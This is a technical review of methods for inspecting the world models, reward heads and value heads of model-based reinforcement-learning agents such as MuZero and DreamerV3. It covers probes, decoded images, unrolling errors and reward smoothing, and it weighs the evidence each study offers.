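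A *probe* is a small model, often a linear regression, that predicts one known quantity, such as a ball's horizontal position, from a frozen latent state. Its usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A high score shows that the probe can extract the information from the latent state, but not that the agent uses it. To test whether the agent does, a researcher can change the latent state along the direction the probe found and check whether the agent's predictions change to match.

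None of these methods alone shows the predicted reward or value. Inspecting those predictions requires feeding the same latent state to the reward or value head and comparing the output with a reference.

### MuZero's latent states in MountainCar

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, used projections. They trained small MuZero agents on MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. The true state consists of two numbers, position and velocity, so a researcher can run every possible state through the encoder and plot the whole latent space. They chose a linear projection because non-linear ones might distort the structure of the model.

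The latent state had four numbers, which PCA reduced to three. MuZero rescales every latent state so that its smallest element is 0 and its largest is 1. This leaves only two of the four numbers free to vary, the same number needed to describe the car's state.

Before training, all latent states lay in nearly the same place, and during training they spread out until they filled the available space. Near convergence, the grid of true positions and velocities appeared in the latent space as a curved sheet, stretched in some places and compressed in others. MuZero had therefore recovered most of the car's state, although its training signal came only from rewards.

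de Vries and colleagues then coloured each latent state by the value head's output. States with low values gathered on one side of the plot and states with high values on the other. In the true coordinates, such states are often neighbours, even though the car can't move directly from one to the other and has to take a long path between them. They concluded that MuZero places states close together if the car can quickly get from one to the other.

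The plot only partly supports this. MountainCar has one start region and one goal, so states that are close in travel time also have similar values, as the paper notes. MuZero trains its latent states to predict value, and a grouping by value alone would look much the same. The colours show the value head's predictions without the true values, so the plot can't show whether those predictions are accurate.

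De Vries and colleagues plotted two latent paths for the same successful run. They produced one by encoding every observation, and the other by encoding only the first observation and unrolling the model along the same actions. The paths should coincide if the dynamics function imitates the encoder, but the unrolled path went through a different region of the latent space. The same mismatch appeared repeatedly across experiments and repetitions. This can happen because MuZero's loss never compares the latent states themselves.

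An agent can still act well on such a path. De Vries and colleagues tested this by "blindfolding" agents, letting them see the real state only every so many steps and rely on unrolled states in between. All of the agents still solved MountainCar with one observation every 10 steps, although they had trained on rollouts of only 3 steps. With longer gaps, performance deteriorated for all but one variant, which still solved the task with as many as 200 steps between observations. The test covered a single repetition.

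That variant had an extra loss term that pulled each unrolled state towards the encoding of the real observation. Another loss, tested separately, trained a decoder on the unrolled states. Each loss sped up learning in MountainCar, though ordinary MuZero eventually performed as well. Neither helped in CartPole, a pole-balancing task that gives a reward at every step, and MuZero solved it in only about 75% of runs. The agents were unstable and their results varied widely between runs, so small differences between variants mean little.

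### Decoded observations from five games

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) trained MuZero agents with decoders on five games, all more complex than MountainCar: Go on a 9 by 9 board, Gomoku (five in a row) on a 15 by 15 board, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The agents were small and ran fewer simulations per move during training than the original MuZero, 16 instead of 800 in the board games and 18 instead of 50 in Atari.

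The decoder reverses the structure of the encoder. During training it reconstructs the observation at the encoded state and at each of the five unrolled steps, and the agent's total loss includes the reconstruction error. In Atari, Guei and colleagues gave this error a weight of 25, compared with 1 in board games, and added a second loss that aligns unrolled states with encoded ones. Because the agent was trained partly to make its latent states decodable, they checked whether this had changed how well it plays.

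| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo rating) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout (score) | 358.9 | 383.2 |
| Ms. Pacman (score) | 4,528.7 | 3,732.8 |
| Pong (score) | 19.65 | 20.07 |

Guei and colleagues concluded that the decoder makes no significant difference overall, though not all the individual gaps are small. An Elo gap of 89 points means winning about 62% of games, and the Ms. Pacman score is 21% higher with a decoder. But when they retrained the Go agent with eight different settings of the two extra losses, its rating ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no trend, a wider spread than the Go gap in the table. These results show that agents trained with a decoder play about as well as ordinary ones, but not that their latent states hold the same information.

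Decoding worked better for board games than for Atari. On positions from the end of training, the decoded stones were in the right places. In Atari, the outlines of objects mostly matched, but the ball was missing in Breakout and the ghosts were blurry in Ms. Pacman. Positions from the start of training, when the agent still played badly, came out worse in all five games, with misplaced stones and missing bricks and balls. The trained agent rarely reaches such positions, so its networks have had little recent training on them.

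The decoded images also became worse as the model unrolled further. Guei and colleagues decoded states after 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. Go and Gomoku boards stayed accurate for a few steps and were blurry by 20. In Atari, errors increased with depth, mainly in small and moving objects such as the ball, the paddle and the ghosts. Unrolling did not cause all of the errors, since in Breakout the ball was missing even when the decoder worked from a freshly encoded observation.

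Guei and colleagues also used PCA to project the decoded observations of whole games. In board games, the path the model imagined from the opening position alone stayed close to the real path until the end of the game. In Atari, only the path from five-step unrolls stayed close, which matches the unroll length used in training.

### Reward and value errors along unrolled paths

In the same paper, Guei and colleagues measured the reward and value heads along 500 games from the end of training and 500 from the start. At each time step, they computed the prediction after unrolling from five steps earlier and again from the first position.

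The reward error is the squared difference between the predicted reward and the actual reward from the game. The value error is the squared difference between the value head's outputs on the unrolled state and on the encoded state of the same position. The value error therefore measures only whether the agent's value predictions are consistent with each other, and it would be zero if the value head overrated every position by the same amount.

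Errors generally grew as the model unrolled further, and they were larger on games from early in training. In Go and Gomoku, they rose and fell from move to move because the model predicted the second player's moves less well than the first player's. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, they levelled off after about 100 steps.

In Pong, the reward and value errors had regular spikes, which Guei and colleagues attribute to the model predicting rewards at the wrong time. A small timing error can make the squared reward error large while barely changing the predicted return. If the agent scores a point at step 60 and the model predicts it at step 61, the squared error is 1 at both steps, the same as if the model had missed one point and predicted another that never happened. But the predicted return differs from the true one by only 0.3%, the discount for one step.

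All these measurements follow actions the agent actually took. A tree search also tries actions the agent would never take. He and colleagues, whose work on value equivalence is discussed above, directly measured value errors for policies that take such actions.

### A decoded search tree

Researchers can also decode the positions that the search considers. Guei and colleagues decoded a search tree from near the end of a Gomoku game and compared each decoded board with the true one. The decoded boards were accurate where the moves were legal, but the tree also contained impossible positions. In one node, the search had placed a stone on an occupied point. In others, it had continued after Black had won, and in one of these White completed a row of five as well. The decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurry.

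The search can reach such positions because it checks the rules only at the root. The share of nodes past the end of the game rose as the game neared its end and was larger in larger trees, such as those with 1,600 simulations.

White's late row of five did not change the predicted value, and the values at the nodes below it still favoured Black. To check whether this holds in general, Guei and colleagues unrolled the model through 500 recent games, from the opening to the final position and then for another 100 steps, and compared the value head's output with each game's result. The values remained accurate for about 10 steps past the end, and then the errors grew.

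This test compares the unrolled value with a real outcome, unlike the unrolling errors for value, so it is the paper's strongest evidence that an unrolled value can be right. But it is a favourable case, because the winner is already known at the final position and the value head only has to carry that result forward, as its training encourages. The test is weak evidence about mid-game positions, where the value head has to predict the winner.

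### Whether value errors average out

MuZero plays well even though its unrolled states are inaccurate. Guei and colleagues suggest that its search cancels many of the errors because it chooses moves by averaging many predicted values.

To measure this, they averaged the value head's outputs over *N* consecutive unrolled states and compared the result with the average over the encoded states of the same positions. They used *N* = 1, 15 and 30, which in the board games match the average depths of searches with 1, 400 and more than 10,000 simulations. In Go, averaging cut the error substantially, presumably because overestimates and underestimates in the unrolled values cancelled out. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at around 0.2. In Pong, changing *N* made no significant difference.

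They then connect this to a theorem about UCT, an older rule for tree search. If each simulation of action *i* returns the action's true value plus an error, the average of the simulations is the true value plus $\Delta_i$, the mean error.

UCT still finds the best action in the limit if $\Delta_i$ goes to zero as the search grows. Guei and colleagues assume that individual errors grow with depth, while the average error tends to shrink as predictions accumulate. They conclude that zero-mean noise does not break UCT's guarantee, and that MuZero's errors can be zero-mean.

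The argument has a gap because an average error can shrink without converging to zero. If it fell from 0.5 to 0.2 and stayed there, the assumption would hold but the guarantee would fail. There is also little reason to expect the average error to be zero. MuZero's networks are deterministic, so the same line of play always produces the same error. The nodes of one branch all descend from the same unrolled state, so an error in that state can affect every value below it. MuZero also uses a different selection rule from UCT, with a learned prior.

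The Pong result contradicts the assumption that positive and negative errors cancel. If they did, averaging over 30 states would give a smaller error than averaging over 1. Guei and colleagues infer that the unrolled values in Pong are consistently too high or consistently too low.

An example shows how much this matters. Suppose that action A is worth 0.50 and action B 0.45, and that each simulated value has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that the model overrates B by 0.10. After 25 simulations of each action, B has the higher average about 64% of the time. After 10,000 simulations of each, B has the higher average practically always. The search has removed the noise and kept the bias, so it is now certain of the wrong move. (Timor and colleagues found the same difference between noisy and biased rewards in training.)

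An agent can also play well when its model's mean error isn't zero. If the model overrated A and B by 0.10 each, the search would still choose A. This may happen in Pong, where the agent plays equally well with any number of simulations.

Guei and colleagues also varied the number of simulations in all five games. Larger searches led to stronger play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. The researchers suggest that accumulated value errors eventually harm the search, as the example with action B would lead us to expect. But they measured the averaged errors only in Go, Gomoku and Pong, because the models for those games were more robust, so their explanation for the drop in Breakout and Ms. Pacman remains a guess. The agents had also trained with 18 simulations per move, so searches of thousands were far larger than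 those used in training.

The evidence indicates that value errors partly cancel in Go but not in Pong, and that planning helps up to a point that depends on the game.

### Explaining DreamerV3 with decoded images

Dreamer's decoder lets people see what its world model predicts. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) used this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* to explain an agent's mistakes to people who are not AI experts.

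When an agent does something unexpected, a user may want to know what would have had to be different for it to act as expected. DreamerV3's world model only predicts forwards, so Singh and colleagues added a *reverse world model*, which predicts the previous latent state from a later one and the action in between. They trained it on the same replayed experience in reverse order. The user names the action they expected, and the forward model predicts the state it would have led to. From that state, the reverse model predicts one that would have come before it, which a decoder turns into an image.

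In the experiment, agents had to make coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, in a two-dimensional world similar to Minecraft. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted four agents to unchanging worlds. They then removed, moved or blocked an object in each world so that the agent failed. Seventy people watched videos of the failures along with four snapshots from each. For 37 of the participants, each snapshot came with an image from the reverse model. All participants had to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

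Participants who saw the generated images were right 65% of the time, against 27% for the others. They did better in all four scenarios. The hardest was the removal of an object that the recipe didn't need, which 27% identified with the images and 3% without. People with the images also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and they took about as long as the others.

The images are useful but limited as explanations. Singh and colleagues removed the reward and continuation data before training the reverse model, and the model doesn't use the actor or the critic. Its image shows a scene that, according to past experience, could have preceded the expected action. Establishing that the agent would choose that action there would require giving the scene to the actor. In this experiment the actor probably would have chosen it, because each agent had experienced only one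 version of its world. The participants' task was also close to spotting the difference between two pictures.

### SkyDreamer's decoded states

A decoder can reconstruct physical quantities instead of images. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) trained a Dreamer-type agent in simulation to race a drone from camera input. Its decoder learns to reconstruct quantities that the simulator knows but the drone's sensors don't directly supply, such as its position, velocity, camera angle and physical properties, so the drone can report estimates of them while it flies. The researchers chose this partly because decoded images are often blurry, while a position in metres can be checked.

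In simulation, Verraest and colleagues tested 20 drones with randomly varied properties. The position estimates had a standard deviation of 10 to 15 cm, the velocity estimates about 0.5 m/s, and the camera angles about 1 degree. The agent also estimated the propellers' thrust and maximum speed well, but not drag or how strongly the propellers turn the drone sideways. Some estimates drifted over a flight of 2,000 steps because training had used sequences of at most 256.

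In one real flight, the maximum motor speed fell from 3,200 to 2,200 radians per second as the battery ran down. It had never been below 2,480 in training, but the decoded estimate still followed the measured speed, and the drone adjusted its path and finished its laps.

The decoded position also helps to control the drone. When it shows that the drone has passed a gate, the system gives the agent information about the next ones. On one flight the estimated position never crossed the threshold for passing a gate, so the flight had to be aborted, and Verraest and colleagues moved the threshold by 15 cm. The other decoded quantities are not used for control, and they are not always reliable. Some training runs produced worse estimates of the drone's properties, but the resulting policies didn't fly significantly worse.

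SkyDreamer has a reward head, but its published readouts are of the drone's state. These decoded states could be used to check the reward head, because the reward in this task is a known function of position, rotation and gate passages. The main term gives 5 points per metre of progress towards the next gate. If the decoded positions in an imagined rollout show 2 metres of progress and no gate passage, the total reward should be about 10, so a prediction of 20 from the reward head would be inconsistent with the decoded states.

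### Probing IRIS and DIAMOND

The agents IRIS and DIAMOND, like Dreamer, learn their behaviour inside a learned simulator. IRIS turns each Atari frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. DIAMOND generates the next frame with a diffusion model, as image generators do. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) fitted probes to both agents on Breakout and Pong, using 10,000 frames per game and the true positions from the Atari's memory.

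On Breakout, linear probes decoded the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND. They decoded its vertical position less accurately, with an R² of 0.58 and 0.57. R² was above 0.99 for the paddle's position and the score. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, R² for the ball was at least 0.95.

In the control tests, probes on a randomly initialized model and probes trained on shuffled labels both failed. A linear probe on the raw pixels also failed for the ball, but it reached above 0.99 for the paddle and the score. Because the paddle and the score are just as easy to read from the screen, only the ball results are evidence of what the world model learned. Even for the ball, a probe on the output of IRIS's image encoder, before the transformer, already reached 0.83, so most of this information comes from encoding the current frame. Single-frame probes also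 can't measure how well the model predicts the next frame.

Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses the representations identified with the probes. Shifting the latent states in the fifth transformer layer further along the probe's direction changed the predicted next tokens more, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between the size of the shift and the size of the change. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these representations.

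The evidence is weaker than that. Pushing a network's internal vector further in almost any direction will change its output more, and the paper includes no comparison with shifts of the same length in random directions. The measurement also records only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to where the shifted state put it. The effect for the ball was small, too. Its KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, was 0.002, compared with 0.033 for the paddle and more than 1 when Zhang replaced the token for the region with the score and bricks. The results for this intervention cover only that one layer of IRIS.

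The probes decode the score already on the screen, which is not a prediction of reward. An agent's forecast of future points would have to come from its reward or value head, and the study didn't probe for those.

A probe can recover the state perfectly from a world model that predicts badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this in CartPole with an artificial model whose latent state was the true state. When they added noise to its predictions of the next state, the planner's reward fell, but probes still recovered the state perfectly at every noise level because the encoding of the current observation hadn't changed.

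An alternative, *latent rollout consistency*, compares the latent state after *H* imagined steps with the one the encoder computes from the real observation at that step. The score is an R², so 100% is perfect. On CartPole, DreamerV3 scored 95% after 10 steps and 82% after 30 when it received the true state as input, but only 64% after 10 steps when it learned from images. Across the study's three simple control tasks, agents often earned high rewards despite inaccurate rollouts. Probes also recovered velocities less accurately than positions.

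This measure is close to de Vries and colleagues' comparison of encoded and unrolled paths in MuZero and has the same limitation. A low score means the imagined latent states differ from the encoded ones, but the reward and value heads might still give the right outputs on both. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the idea that good control implies an accurate model. All three of their tasks were simple and deterministic.

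### Which studies read reward or value

Among these studies, only the work on MuZero reads the heads that this report is about.

| Reading | What it covers | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured latent map, MuZero in MountainCar | Value | None |
| Decoded images, MuZero in five games | Scene | Real observations |
| Unrolling errors, MuZero in Atari | Reward | Rewards received |
| Unrolling errors, MuZero in five games | Value | The same value head on encoded states |
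| Values past the end of Gomoku games | Value | Results of the games |
| Reverse world model, DreamerV3 | Scene | Participants' answers |
| Decoded states, SkyDreamer | Position, motion and physical properties | Simulator and motion capture |
| Probes, IRIS and DIAMOND | Ball, paddles and score | The Atari's memory |
| Latent rollout consistency, DreamerV3 and others | Agreement of imagined and encoded states | The agent's own encoder |

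Interpreting the reward and value heads of Dreamer-type agents requires a plot of predicted against received reward. *DREAMSTEER* (2026), a robotics paper, makes a similar comparison for value. It uses a latent world model to choose between a robot's candidate movements, and compares a value model's scores on real video clips with its scores on imagined rollouts of the same length. The scores don't need to be accurate. They only need to rank imagined futures in the same order as real ones, because the choice of action depends on the ranking.

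### What a blurred image means

A blurred image can come from the decoder or from the latent state. If a ball is missing from the image, for example, the latent state may have lost it, or the decoder may not have learned to draw it.

A decoder trained on average squared error can leave out small objects with almost no increase in its error. A ball that covers 4 pixels of a 96 by 96 image makes up 0.04% of the picture. In Guei and colleagues' Breakout agent, the decoder couldn't reproduce the ball even from a fresh observation. Yet the agent scored about 359 points, which it could hardly have done without tracking the ball, so its latent state must have contained information about the ball that the decoder missed.

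Tests with other settings point the same way. In Breakout, the decoded images were mostly wrong when the decoder's loss had a weight of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more. The extra loss that aligns latent states also made the images clearer. Scores stayed between 331 and 384 without a clear trend, so agents that play about equally well can produce good or bad images, depending on how strongly they were trained to produce them. A higher weight both trains the decoder and pushes more of the image into the latent state, and the experiment can't fully separate these two effects.

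A MuZero latent state that omits part of the image may be working as intended, since *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes value-equivalent models as discarding whatever the optimal value doesn't need. A blurred score display could therefore be harmless, but a missing ball would be a problem because the optimal value depends on it.

A third source of blur is uncertainty about what will happen next. If a ghost in Ms. Pacman might go left or right, a decoder that minimizes squared error will draw a faint ghost in each place, because that is the average of the two futures. Dreamer's pictures can be sharper because it can sample one future at random, which MuZero's deterministic model can't do, but any single picture may be wrong.

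Errors in images decoded from deeply unrolled states may come from the decoder itself. Guei and colleagues trained their decoders on at most five unrolled steps, so a state 20 steps deep is as far outside the decoder's training range as it is outside that of the other heads.

A decoded image may lack the ball because the latent states lack it or because the decoder fails to show it. The cleanest way to find out is to freeze the agent and train a new decoder or probe on those states. If the new one recovers the ball, the old decoder was at fault. If it doesn't, the information may be missing, or the new decoder or probe may be too weak to extract it. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, Zhang's linear probe did worse than guessing the average for the ball's horizontal position (R² of −0.27), but a small neural network reached 0.91 on the same layer. The linear probe had failed even though the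 information was there.

*See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) trains decoders on a navigation model after the model itself has been trained. The decoders recovered free space, depth and the layout of objects from a latent state that the model had imagined 0.4 seconds ahead. They were more accurate than decoders using features that four pretrained image networks had computed from the real future frame. A decoder could recover three-dimensional occupancy even though the model had no training loss for it. The printed examples were selected to show the model's strengths.

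Decoded images don't show whether the reward and value predictions are right. In the Gomoku tree, the boards beyond the end of the game were blurry, while the values stayed accurate for about 10 steps. A decoder may also produce a perfect board from a latent state on which the value head is badly wrong. To test the value head, a researcher has to apply it to the unrolled state and compare its output with what the agent goes on to receive.

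## Predicted against received reward in Dreamer

The simplest way to check a reward head is to plot its predictions beside the received rewards at each step of an episode. A peak in the received rewards without a matching predicted peak is a missed reward, and a predicted peak where the agent received no reward is a false positive. The plot shows errors that an average would hide. If an episode of 1,000 steps has ten rewards of 1, a head that always predicts 0 misses every reward but has a mean squared error of only 0.01.

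On latent states encoded from real observations, the plot tests the reward head alone. On imagined states, it also tests the dynamics predictor.

### Rewards that DreamerV3 misses

*DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) plots predicted against received reward for DreamerV3 on four tasks with sparse rewards, which arrive on only a few steps.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
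| RoboDesk (modified) | Push a block into a bin, push another off the table and press a button, in that order | 300 for each |
| Hand | Turn a block in a robot hand to a series of orientations | 300 for each |
| Earthmoving | Pick up rocks with a wheel loader and dump them in a truck | Depends on the mass of rock |
| Crafter | Survive in a two-dimensional world similar to Minecraft | 1 for each of 22 achievements, the first time only |

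RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving also give frequent small rewards for partial progress. In RoboDesk these are typically between 0 and 10 per step.

In all four tasks, the reward head failed to predict many of the sparse rewards, and in Crafter it missed most kinds of them. Some are hard even for a person to see. In RoboDesk, for example, a reward arrives when the block first touches the bin, and the camera images just before and after look almost the same.

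The agent failed at the same steps as its reward head. In RoboDesk, the head did not reliably predict the reward for the second task, and the agent got stuck after learning the first. In Earthmoving, the head missed the rewards for dumping, and the agent often dropped its rocks outside the truck. This doesn't show which failure caused the other, since an agent that rarely finishes a task also gives its reward head few examples to learn from. But if the head missed a reward, that would be enough to stall the agent, because the critic in this version of DreamerV3 learned only from predicted rewards.

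### Whether the loss explains the misses

Lee and colleagues blame the squared-error loss. As with the mistimed points in Pong, predicting a reward of 1 one step too early gives a loss of 2, because both steps are wrong, while predicting 0 throughout gives a loss of 1. They conclude that a reward head that can't predict the timing reliably minimizes its loss by leaving the reward out.

To test this, suppose a reward of 1 falls on one of three steps with equal chance, and the reward head can't tell which. The table gives the expected loss for three ways of predicting it. The last column is the two-hot classification loss with bins at 0 and 1, where a confident prediction puts 99% of the probability on one bin.

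| Prediction | Squared error | Absolute error | Two-hot loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at one step, 0 at the others | 1.33 | 1.33 | 6.16 |
| 0 at every step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.63 |
| One third at each step | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.91 |

As Lee and colleagues argue, predicting 0 is better than a confident guess at the timing, but spreading the reward over the three steps gives a lower squared error than predicting 0. A reward head that minimised squared error would not leave the reward out. The spread predictions add up to the right total, so they would serve the actor almost as well as perfectly timed ones.

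The explanation also doesn't match DreamerV3's loss. Hafner and colleagues trained the reward head with a two-hot loss, which favors a spread prediction over leaving the reward out by an even larger margin. Leaving the reward out is best only under absolute error.

Other causes are more likely. DreamerV3's reward head starts out predicting 0 everywhere, so a head trained on few examples of a reward will fail to predict it whatever the loss. The latent state may also lack the information needed to predict the reward. In Crafter, only the first drink of water earns the achievement reward, so the latent state has to record whether the agent has drunk before.

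The scale on which the head averages its bins can also shrink the prediction of a large reward. The 2023 version of DreamerV3 averages on a logarithmic scale. If such a head correctly gives a reward of 300 a one-third chance at each of three steps, its output at each step is about 5.7 instead of 100. The three outputs add up to 17 and would be hard to tell from the ordinary small rewards on a plot of RoboDesk. These figures are calculated, and Lee and colleagues did not test the effect. It could matter in RoboDesk and Hand, but much less in Crafter, where a reward of 1 would come out as 0.26 per step instead of 0.33.

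### Smoothing the reward

DreamSmooth's remedy is to change the rewards before the agent learns from them. After each episode, it replaces the reward at each step with a weighted average of the rewards around it:

$$\tilde r_t=\sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i\, r_{\mathrm{clip}(t+i,\,0,\,T)},\qquad \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i=1$$

Here *T* is the last step of the episode, *L* is how far the averaging reaches, and the weights $f_i$ form the *kernel*. The clip keeps the index inside the episode. The agent trains only on the smoothed rewards.

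Lee and colleagues tried three kernels. The uniform kernel gives equal weight to nine steps, so a reward of 300 becomes about 33 on each step from four before the event to four after it. The Gaussian kernel has a standard deviation of 3 steps and turns the same reward into a bump with a peak of about 40. The exponential moving average (EMA) uses only past rewards, so the smoothed reward starts at the event and fades afterwards. (The paper's equation and its code disagree about how fast it fades. With the setting for Crafter, the code leaves 70% of the reward on the original step and the equation 30%.)

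Smoothing reduces the penalty for timing errors. With the Gaussian kernel and a reward of 1, a prediction that is one step late has a total squared error of about 0.005, compared with 0.094 for predicting 0. A late prediction has the lower error until it is about five steps off. Without smoothing, a prediction that is one step late has twice the error of predicting 0.

The weights add up to 1, so smoothing usually keeps an episode's total reward the same. Clipping changes the total near the end because it repeats the last step's reward. With the nine-step uniform kernel, a reward on the last step would add two thirds more to the total than it did before smoothing.

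With Gaussian or uniform smoothing, DreamerV3 learned faster and reached higher scores in RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving. Its scores hardly changed on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated movement tasks, or on six Atari games, where rewards are easier to predict. Smoothing also helped two other model-based agents, TD-MPC and MBPO, in the Hand task, though MBPO needed recorded demonstrations to make any progress. Most of these comparisons used three training runs per method. Because only the rewards changed, the comparisons are better evidence that reward prediction held the agent back than the fact that missed rewards coincided with failed behaviour.

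### How the 15 of 19 result was measured

In Crafter, Lee and colleagues also counted how often the head detected each achievement. Smoothing improved the detection rate for 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents reached.

However, the two agents had different detection thresholds. A detection means that, at the exact step of the event, the head predicts more than half of the reward it was trained on. For ordinary DreamerV3, the threshold is 0.5. If the smoothed agent used the Gaussian kernel, its peak reward was 0.133 and its threshold 0.067, so a prediction of 0.1 would count as a detection for the smoothed agent and a miss for the ordinary one. In the three-step example, the ideal head predicts one third at each step, so it would score zero at the ordinary agent's threshold.

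The count also ignores false positives. A head that predicted 0.07 at every step of every episode would count as detecting every isolated achievement by the smoothed agent's standard. The plots are better evidence for the result, because they show that the smoothed head's peaks mostly line up with real events.

### Other explanations that Lee and colleagues tested

They used RoboDesk to test whether something other than timing could explain the misses.

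If the problem is that the reward head sees too few rewards, training on more of them should help. Lee and colleagues tested this by choosing a sequence that contained a sparse reward for half of the samples. The resulting agent did better than ordinary DreamerV3 but learned more slowly than one trained with reward smoothing, so scarcity explains part of the problem. Oversampling also requires someone to decide in advance which rewards matter.

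Larger reward heads made almost no difference. The original head had 4 layers of 768 units, and even one with 6 layers of 1,280 units did not match the smoothed agent.

Lee and colleagues also tried squared error and absolute error in place of the two-hot loss. The problem remained with both, and absolute error made performance much worse, as expected from the three-step example. Smoothing helped under all three losses. But all three used the logarithm of the reward as their target, so the logarithmic scale may still cause some of the shortfall.

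### False positives in Crafter

The good results did not extend to Crafter, where the smoothed head detected more achievements but the agents trained with Gaussian and uniform smoothing scored lower than ordinary DreamerV3.

Lee and colleagues suspected that a symmetric kernel causes false positives, because it moves part of each reward to steps before the event, so the head has to predict a reward that the agent hasn't earned yet and might never earn. To test this, they trained agents with two one-sided kernels, each spreading a reward equally over five steps. One covered the event and the four steps after it, and the other covered the event and the four steps before it.

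| Kernel | Steps that receive part of the reward | Rank of Crafter score | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past rewards only | Event and 4 after | Best | Fewer |
| Symmetric | 4 before to 4 after | Middle | More |
| Future rewards only | 4 before and event | Worst | More |

For example, an agent might walk up to a diamond and turn back one step before mining it. If the reward head has learned that this approach usually ends in mining, it can still predict up to 0.8 of reward with the future-only kernel, compared with 0.44 with the nine-step symmetric kernel and 0 with the past-only kernel. This order matches the scores. Because the actor trains on these predictions, it may learn to approach diamonds without mining them.

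The evidence is suggestive, consisting of learning curves and plots of five episodes per kernel, with no count of false positives. It also doesn't fully explain why symmetric smoothing worked well in the other three tasks. Lee and colleagues point out that Crafter has many sources of sparse reward, which gives the reward head more chances for false positives.

Past-only kernels also have a theoretical advantage. Lee and colleagues prove that smoothing over past rewards, with suitable discounting, leaves the optimal policy unchanged as long as the state includes the history. A smoothed reward that depends on the future also depends on the agent's later actions, so it is no longer a fixed function of the state, and the guarantee does not extend to the learned reward head.

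Later work found similar limits to reward smoothing. *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (2025) found that smoothing helped in most environments but hurt in the most complex one, and hurt badly when used from the start of training. Smoothing penalties also hurt, so its method smooths only high rewards. *SLOPE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, added Gaussian smoothing to another model-based agent, MoDem, and found no significant gain on tasks with purely sparse rewards, where smoothing can spread a reward only after the agent has found it.

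### Does better reward prediction mean better behaviour?

Crafter isn't the only case in which reward accuracy didn't match performance. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues, 2020) compared five world-model designs on seven control tasks with image observations. One was PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor. Four of the designs predicted both images and rewards, and the fifth predicted only rewards. Each agent used a planner, with no policy or value head, to search for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward over a short horizon, so errors in those predictions directly affected its choices.

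Babaeizadeh and colleagues first let each agent collect its own data, then pooled all the data and trained the five designs on the same set. The table shows the correlation between reward error and score. A negative number means more accurate reward predictions went with higher scores. For the last two columns, they trained two of the designs at several sizes, each on data it collected itself.

| Task | Five designs, same data | Image-space model, own data | PlaNet, own data |
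|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | −0.98 | −0.09 | 0.17 |
| Reacher easy | −0.62 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Cartpole swingup | −0.53 | −0.69 | 0.72 |
| Cartpole balance | 0.86 | −0.85 | 0.93 |
| Finger spin | −0.47 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Ball in cup | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Walker walk | −0.61 | 0.94 | −0.84 |

On shared data, models that predicted reward better mostly scored higher. Babaeizadeh and colleagues call this correlation strong, but each number in that column is based on five models. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and only the cheetah result does. The ball-in-cup correlation means little because all five designs scored above 900 out of 1,000.

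When the agents collected their own data, reward prediction error correlated positively with score in 10 of the 14 cases, so models with worse reward predictions tended to score higher. Image error correlated negatively with score in 13 of the 14 cases.

The researchers attribute the difference to exploration. A model that fits its current data closely may keep leading the planner back to familiar states, while one that overestimates the reward in new states leads it there to collect better data. Babaeizadeh and Erhan give the same explanation in Google's summary of the work, *Evaluating Design Trade-offs in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

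An extra test only partly supports this. Babaeizadeh and colleagues trained the models on low-reward cheetah runs and tested them on high-reward ones. The two designs with the best scores underestimated the high rewards. A third design extrapolated better, but it had performed poorly, probably because its predictions were too optimistic.

There may also be a simpler reason. An agent that never gets off the floor receives almost no reward at any step, which its reward head can easily learn to predict, so its reward error is low because its behaviour is bad. Comparing the reward errors of two agents is informative only if both heads make predictions for the same episodes.

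Even perfect reward predictions did not guarantee good behaviour. In the reacher task, the planner scored 85 with the true simulator and 588 with a learned model that predicted only rewards. Babaeizadeh and colleagues attribute the low score to the short planning horizon, which leaves out later rewards.

### Checking imagined rewards in DreamerV3

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, compared predicted and received reward on imagined states. At every step, their trained DreamerV3 agent imagined the next 16 steps. Once those steps had happened, they computed

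$$e_{\text{rew}}=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left|\hat r_{t+i}-r_{t+i}\right|$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $r$ the received one. They wanted to use a rise in this error, or in the matching error for observations, as a warning that the agent is in an unfamiliar situation.

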